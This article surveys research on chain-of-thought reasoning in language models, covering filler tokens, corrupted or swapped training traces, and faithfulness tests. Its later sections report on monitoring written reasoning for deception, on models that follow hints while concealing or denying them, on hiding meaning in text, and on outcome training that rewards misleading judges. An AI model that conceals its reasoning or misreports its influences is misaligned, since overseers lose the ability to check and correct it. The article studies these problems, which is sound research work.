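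The mistakes in the exemplars also had little in common. One exemplar had a subtraction where there should have been an addition, and another had a stray 6, which together give no rule that the model could apply to a third problem. The exemplars did share a form. They all took numbers from the question, combined them in order and ended with "The answer is". If every exemplar had contained the same mistake, the model might have repeated it.

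Wang and colleagues similarly thought that the model had already learned to reason in training and that the exemplars mainly specified the form of the output. None of the changes significantly affected Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained on chains of thought for the same kinds of task. The researchers also saw a drawback in that a model may ignore information in the prompt that conflicts with what it learned in training. The exemplars would have failed, for example, if someone had actually wanted the model to write invalid reasoning. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) showed the model invalid reasoning alongside valid reasoning so that it could learn from the contrast.

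None of this shows that the model can solve problems without writing correct steps itself. It did badly when exemplars that Kojima and colleagues took from a different task led it to skip the calculation.

### Dots in place of reasoning

Replacing the model's own steps with dots removes their content. The dots are an example of filler tokens, meaningless tokens placed before an answer instead of reasoning. Kshitij Sachan tested filler tokens on several models in a 2023 post, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, and found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

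In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to use dots before answering whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers do, because their digits add up to 10 in each position, which leaves 0 when the carry is ignored. With 12 three-digit numbers, the model was right 100% of the time with dots and 66% of the time without them, which is close to guessing on this dataset. With six numbers, it could learn the task with or without dots.

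The dots help because each one gives the network another position at which to compute. At every dot, one layer can add a different pair of numbers, and the next layer can look for a third number that completes the sum. The final pass then checks whether there was a match at any dot. All of this happens in parallel, so the dots make the computation wider but not deeper and cannot help with a long list of cup swaps.

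In a second task, the model had to count matching pairs in a disguised list. It scored 95.1% with a chain of thought, 93.6% with filler, which here repeated the input with dots in between, and 78.7% with neither.

Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues had to mix examples containing dots with written solutions that listed the sums of all the pairs, which showed the model a method it could carry out in parallel. A model trained on dots alone did no better than one without them. Training on solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not work either. Most human reasoning has this structure, so models seemed unlikely to learn to use dots from ordinary text.

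In 2025, however, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that several recent models benefited from filler without any special training. He gave them 907 fairly easy competition problems and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems without filler and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Dots, meaningless Latin and repeating the problem several times worked about as well. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

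A reader suggested that the filler might help only by signaling that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt reworded the prompt that introduced the filler, and it made almost no difference, so the model was probably using the extra positions to compute. But with up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems, and filler provided only about an eighth of that improvement. Filler may also help mainly with arithmetic, which featured heavily in the test. Another reader found no significant gain with DeepSeek V3.

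### Training on the wrong steps

If a model can learn to use dots, it might also learn to use steps that belong to a different problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with 30-by-30 mazes. They ran A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first, and recorded each cell it considered or finished with. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned to write the search record and then the path, and another learned to write only the path. A third learned to write the search record from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the maze it was given.

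| Training text | Mazes of the type used in training | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct search record and path | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Search record from another maze and correct path | 83.3% | 11.7% |

After reinforcement learning, the model trained on swapped records solved 99.5% of the familiar type of maze, compared with 89.6% for the one trained on correct records. The first model never wrote a valid record of a search. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped records grew. They concluded that the records' consistency matters more than their meaning. A position paper by the same group, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), says more cautiously that what matters is "perhaps a consistent pattern in the training data".

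Records from other mazes may help by acting as filler. Such a record cannot track the search in the current maze, but it gives the network many extra positions at which to work on that maze. In a mixed training set, nothing indicates whether the record being written is reliable, which would explain the dip. If so, the maze results show that a network can find a path without a written search, but the content of steps can still matter, as it did on the long lists of cup shuffles that He and colleagues tested.

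Reasoning in mathematics also proved sensitive to some kinds of damage. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 4,618 long solutions by a reasoning model. Here are its average scores on four math benchmarks after training on different versions of those solutions:

| Training solutions | Average score |
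|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps affected by insertions from elsewhere | 44.5% |

Solutions with a wrong answer were nearly as useful as correct ones. The explanation in *Shape of Thought* (2025) is that such a solution usually contains many correct steps that a model can reuse. The scores are somewhat noisy because two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, but the difference between the effects of damaging the details and damaging the order is large.

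Replacing digits in the training data with random ones shows how much error a model can tolerate in training. A random replacement is the right digit one time in ten, so with 70% of the digits replaced, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. A model that learns these frequencies will still assign the right digit the highest probability. With all the digits replaced, every digit is equally likely, and the model learns to write numbers at random. It then scores 2.7%, far below its starting score, which is good evidence that the content of the model's own steps matters in mathematics.

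Li and colleagues' experiment with the digits goes against their own summary of their findings, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" A safer conclusion is that a model that can already calculate doesn't need every training solution to be accurate, while shuffled solutions teach it to write steps that don't follow from one another.

The maze results are harder to reconcile with those from shuffled steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, and reported largely similar results, so training from scratch does not explain the difference. The task may explain it, because every maze has the same format and asks for the same kind of answer, whereas each math problem needs its own sequence of calculations.

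### Removing steps from a finished solution

Another way to find out which steps matter is to take a solution that a model has already written and tamper with it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step at a time, made the model answer at that point and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this twice for each step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those changed too. The second test can reveal a step that is sufficient to lead the model to its answer even when the surrounding steps have made it unnecessary. The score of a step s is the average size of the two effects:

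score(s) = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

By this measure, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH changed the probability by half a percentage point or less, as did more than 30% of those by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Deleting the highest-scoring steps reduced accuracy quickly.

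The model could not necessarily have skipped half of its work. The researchers needed the complete solution to know which steps to delete, and a step that can be deleted without changing the final answer may have helped the model find the next one. A shortened solution may also still contain the result, which makes the question easy to answer.

A better test is whether a model can learn to write the shorter version. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of its own solutions with half the steps removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while the average length fell from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of one third that the paper reports as 66%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% with a fifth fewer tokens. *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning Eliciting Efficient Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shortened training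 solutions worked if they kept the key steps and the overall structure, but not if they were oversimplified.

Researchers still disagree about what these results imply for the leading models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group behind the maze experiments, compared the steps to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. He thinks the words matter little as long as they make the right answer more likely. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the company's model reasons "like a human would". He dismissed Apple's puzzle results as the result of a training quirk in older models, but this reply does not address the experiments with swapped records or deleted steps.

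Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that findings from small open models may not apply to the newest ones. Outsiders cannot easily check, because experiments that edit individual steps need a model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish.

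## Whether the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer

A written solution can look convincing and still be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. Researchers have tested three properties of written reasoning that are easy to confuse:

| Question | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Are the steps correct? | Check each step | The answer is right, but one of the steps is false |
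| Does the answer depend on the steps? | Remove or change the steps | The answer stays the same whatever the steps are |
| Do the steps disclose what drove the answer? | Add an influence, such as a hint, to the prompt | The model follows the hint but gives other reasons |

Written reasoning is faithful if the answer depends on it and it discloses what influenced the answer, even if the steps are wrong. A model can write correct steps that don't affect its answer, or rely completely on incorrect ones. Most of the evidence from 2022 concerned correctness, which is easier to check than dependence or disclosure.

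### Right answers with wrong steps

Wei and colleagues described a chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that could suggest how the model might have reached an answer and where it went wrong. They added that "fully characterizing a model's computations that support an answer" remained an open question.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports a manual check of 50 correct GSM8K solutions from the largest LaMDA, done to see how often the reasoning was correct too. The main text counts two solutions that reached the answer by coincidence, while the appendix counts one. The researchers thank a reader for pointing out a mistake in their original analysis, so one of the figures may be left over from before the correction. In the clear case, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third of them go swimming, another third go into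 a cave, and the task is to find how many are left. The model worked out that each of those two groups has 12 penguins and answered 12, which is also the number left.

The count also depends on how strictly one judges the reasoning. In a problem about two houses, the model wrote that each house had 12 bedroom windows, although the two had 12 altogether, and still reached the right total. In another, it wrote that guests ate 14 pieces of pie when 14 were left over, then subtracted 14 from 40 and correctly answered 26. Wei and colleagues counted both solutions as correct with minor imperfections. They also read 50 wrong solutions and found that 23 needed only a small repair, so reasoning that leads to a wrong answer can still be mostly right.

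They warned that multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions make it much easier to be right by accident, as Kojima and colleagues found on CommonsenseQA.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind measured such mistakes on a larger scale in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They had people read 200 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers from each of ten versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and mark the first serious mistake. Some versions had learned only from outcomes, through fine-tuning on the model's own solutions that ended in the right answer, as in STaR. Others had learned from the process, by imitating solutions that people had written. Some also used a verifier to choose among 96 solutions.

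| Training | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcomes, with a verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, with a verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with a verifier | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two versions gave about the same number of wrong answers, but the one trained on outcomes made more mistakes in the steps leading to right answers. For example, in one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model worked out that he uses 6 masks a day, wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and correctly answered 12 for two days.

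The measurements are noisy because the readers often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if both readers had to object to a solution, and rise to 31.7% if one objection were enough. The difference between the first two versions is therefore uncertain, though the pattern was similar when the researchers added a verifier.

The verifier in the table was trained only on whether each solution ended in the right answer. Yet its ratings agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, and with the correctness of the final answers only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They cautioned that this might be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. They also warned that written reasoning need not represent the model's internal reasoning, and that most of the reasoning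 may take place inside the network.

### Proofs about invented animals

A model may already know the answer to an ordinary question and need no reasoning. To avoid this, Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, generated small worlds with invented creatures such as the "wumpus". They also used worlds with real animals for comparison. One question about real animals states that cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous and Fae is a cat, then asks whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous.

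The sentences were so simple that a program could translate each written step into formal logic and check it. Saparov and He ran 48 experiments of 400 questions each, using eight examples with proofs, and focused on text-davinci-002. In five-step proofs set in the invented worlds, 93.2% of the model's steps followed strictly from what came before and 5.9% were invalid.

The model's main weakness was planning. It often took a valid step that did not help the proof, then failed to return to the proof. For example, if Fae is a carnivore and carnivores are mammals, then Fae is a mammal, but this does not help to show that Fae is not herbivorous. When the rules appeared in the reverse of the order the proof needed, the model's accuracy on five-step proofs fell to chance.

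Final-answer accuracy tracked the share of sound proofs fairly well, as long as Saparov and He allowed proofs to skip steps. The model did much better in worlds that matched reality, and its accuracy there did not fall when proofs grew from three steps to five. Saparov and He attributed this to background knowledge, which let the model skip steps. In such cases, the written proof was correct but probably not the whole basis of the answer.

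### Explanations that contradict the text or the answer

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, checked explanations in two ways. They asked whether an explanation agreed with the text in the prompt, and whether the answer followed from the explanation. In their simplest test, the prompt lists facts, such as that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, and asks who hangs out with a student. They used 250 questions of this type, and a program judged the explanations:

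| Model | Order | Correct answers | Explanation agrees with the text | Answer follows from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | Explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| text-davinci-001 | Answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | Explanation first | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | Answer first | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

When text-davinci-001 wrote an explanation before answering, more than a third of its answers did not follow from the explanation. In a harder test using encyclopedia passages, the model correctly copied that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older.

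When the same model gave the answer first, its explanation nearly always supported the answer, but almost half of the explanations contradicted the text. The model wrote whatever facts would fit the answer it had already given. A close match between explanation and answer is therefore no evidence that the explanation produced the answer, and may even suggest that it didn't.

Ye and Durrett found that when the model gave its explanation before its answer in the encyclopedia test, 80% of cases had either an accurate explanation and a right answer or an inaccurate explanation and a wrong answer. A false explanation is therefore a useful sign that the answer may be wrong, whether or not it caused the mistake.

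### Forcing the answer to follow from the steps

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, tried to build a system that could reach an answer only through its steps. They began by defining valid reasoning. A problem supplies a set of statements C, and step k consists of some selected statements sₖ and an inference iₖ. The reasoning is valid if, for every k,

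each statement in sₖ is in C or is an earlier inference, and iₖ follows logically from sₖ

An ordinary chain of thought can break either condition, because nothing stops the model from making up a fact or drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow. Creswell and Shanahan divided the work among separately fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy selects statements by number, so it can't invent any. A second draws an inference from those statements without access to the question, so it can't steer toward an answer. A third decides whether the inference is enough to answer the question. In multiple-choice tests, it then picks the option closest to the inference, again without the question in its prompt.

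They compared this system with a model trained to write a proof and then the answer. The test used logic problems about whether a statement is true or false. In one version, they removed the facts and left only general rules, which made a valid proof impossible:

| System | Rules only | Rules and facts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate selection and inference | 29.5% | 78.3% |
| Proof, then answer | 61.2% | 65.4% |

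Without the facts, the system scored only 29.5%, which is a good sign because it usually replied that it could not answer. The other model did almost as well without the facts as with them. It had learned to write a proof every time, but its answers hardly depended on those proofs. Creswell and Shanahan suspected that it was matching words in the question with words in the rules.

They also swapped the statements supplied with science questions for statements from unrelated problems. Their system then answered 9.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 30.0% for the model that wrote a proof first. The 30.0% score is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the example question in their paper has four options and guessing among four would score 25%.

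Making the answer depend on the steps did not reduce accuracy. The system solved 88.1% of the logic problems when it searched for the best sequence of steps. But someone has to supply the relevant statements in advance, and an individual inference can still be wrong. The design also shows only how the parts pass results to each other, not what happens inside the network during each inference.

### What alignment researchers hoped for and feared in 2022

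Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, hoped that written steps would keep powerful systems understandable. In April, the research organization Ought argued for supervising how a system works, not only its results. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) compares this to how engineers judged the James Webb Space Telescope. They expected it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

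Ought preferred this approach for two reasons. For some important tasks, such as predicting a policy's effects over several decades, the results come too late to train on. A system trained on results may also learn to make them look good by tampering with the measurements or misleading the people who judge it.

Ought also feared that training on outcomes would become the dominant approach. Training a whole system toward one measure of success can almost always improve that measure, but it changes what the parts do until nobody can interpret them separately. Image recognition and language processing both began with more structured systems, but networks trained as a whole replaced them.

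On August 3, 2022, Tamera Lanham published a related proposal called externalized reasoning oversight. A language model would reason in text, and an overseer would check the text for signs of deception. *What is "externalized reasoning oversight"?*, a summary of the idea, lists two requirements. The model must not hide a second meaning in innocent-looking text, and the overseer must itself be safe. Reinforcement learning might undermine the first requirement, because ordinary language may not be the most efficient medium for reasoning. Lanham anticipated a large field of work in which people and other models read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

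Supervising individual steps can improve the written reasoning. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which built on the work of Uesato and colleagues, found that a verifier trained on judgments of individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on outcomes. OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics. But people can rate only the steps the model writes down, so the model could learn to write better solutions without the text becoming a better account of how it chooses its answers.

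Developers have since trained reasoning models largely by rewarding correct results, which is closer to what Ought feared than to what it recommended. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted whether reinforcement learning encourages models to write faithful reasoning.

### Cutting off and altering the reasoning

Lanham later joined Anthropic and helped test the assumption behind the proposal. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (July 2023), Lanham and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning at different points and made the model answer from what was left. If the answer stayed the same after a cut, the missing steps had made no difference to it. In other tests, they inserted mistakes, reworded the steps or replaced them with filler tokens.

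The model often changed its answer on some tasks and hardly ever did on others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on their written steps than smaller ones did.

A capable model may be able to answer an easy question without writing out the steps. If it gives the same answer with and without written reasoning on 90% of questions, then writing the reasoning changed only 10% of its answers, however sensible the reasoning looks. This isn't necessarily deceptive. A person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still write it out as 7 × 4 doubled.

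Even when tests of this kind show that the answer depends on the steps, they can't show why the model wrote those steps instead of others.

### Hidden biases and undisclosed hints

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the prompt's examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasons for that choice without mentioning the pattern. In another experiment, the user suggested an answer. Across 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, these changes to the prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points.

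In these experiments, the answer may well have depended on the written steps. The bias could have changed which steps the model wrote, and those steps could then have led to the biased answer. If so, editing the steps would show that the answer depended strongly on them, even though they left out its main cause, the bias. Researchers therefore need separate tests for whether the answer depends on the steps and whether the steps disclose what influenced it.

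In a list of research directions from 2025, Anthropic warned that language models may "systematically misrepresent" the reasoning behind their behavior. The same year, the company tested whether reasoning models do better in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. They then looked at the cases in which the hint had changed the answer and calculated

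disclosure rate = cases in which the reasoning mentions using the hint / cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer

On average, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, although it was long enough to include it. Both rates were lower on a harder set of questions.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) still describes this as a general problem, citing cases in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using one. Such a statement is worse than not mentioning the hint, because it is false and would mislead anyone checking the reasoning for the hint's influence.

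A chain of thought that only omits something is harder to judge. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, while the title of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states the opposing view. Any explanation leaves something out. A doctor's notes may list the symptoms that support a diagnosis without mentioning that a colleague suggested it, and what they include may still be accurate.

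But if the doctor would have reached a different diagnosis without the colleague, the listed symptoms do not explain the decision. The hint experiments count exactly these cases, in which the model gives a different answer without the hint. They are therefore good evidence that the written reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer, but they do not show that the rest of the reasoning is false or had no effect.

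The measured rate also depends on what researchers count as mentioning the hint. The same model will look less faithful if the text has to say that the model followed the user's suggestion than if it only has to mention the suggestion.

### Tasks that cannot be done without the steps

Kambhampati's group takes the most skeptical position, holding that researchers should not treat intermediate text as a record of thought. The group had trained models on search records from the wrong mazes without harming their accuracy. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He also argued that describing a line of reasoning accurately before giving the solution would be much harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

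Kambhampati's argument assumes that the written steps describe a computation that happens elsewhere, but in some tasks the model computes the answer by writing the steps. When a model tracks five cups by writing their arrangement after every swap, it uses each line to work out the next, and there need not be a separate calculation for the text to describe. The argument is stronger when the model could have answered without the steps, or when something outside them, such as a hint, decided the answer.

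The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives a similar reply, that a sufficiently complicated computation has to go through the written text. The speaker adds that, in practice, models told to keep certain information out of their reasoning often fail to do so.

The first of these reasons fits the theorems on cup swaps and is compatible with the experiments on hints. A model needs written steps for a long calculation, but it can copy a suggested answer or favor option "(A)" in a single pass. Its written reasoning can therefore be informative about how it worked through a long problem but reveal little about why it preferred a particular conclusion.

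This is only partly reassuring. William Merrill, who worked on both the theorems and the experiments with dots, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". Models trained mostly on human writing tend to use words in the usual way, but further training could weaken that tendency. Current models also often fail to hide information, but training could change that too.

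As models improve, they also need written steps for fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve many of Greenblatt's competition problems without writing anything first. The same written solution is therefore weaker evidence of how a stronger model got its answer.

Outsiders also can't see the leading models' raw reasoning. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI released a summary of the model's chain of thought, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Sébastien Bubeck had told the magazine that the company released the chain of thought itself.

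Whether the written reasoning reflects the computation matters little for mathematics, because anyone with the necessary knowledge can check a proof line by line, and a correct proof is valid however the model found it. People can rarely check advice about a medical treatment or a business decision this way. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason", because only then can they trust a model in fields where its answers are hard to verify.
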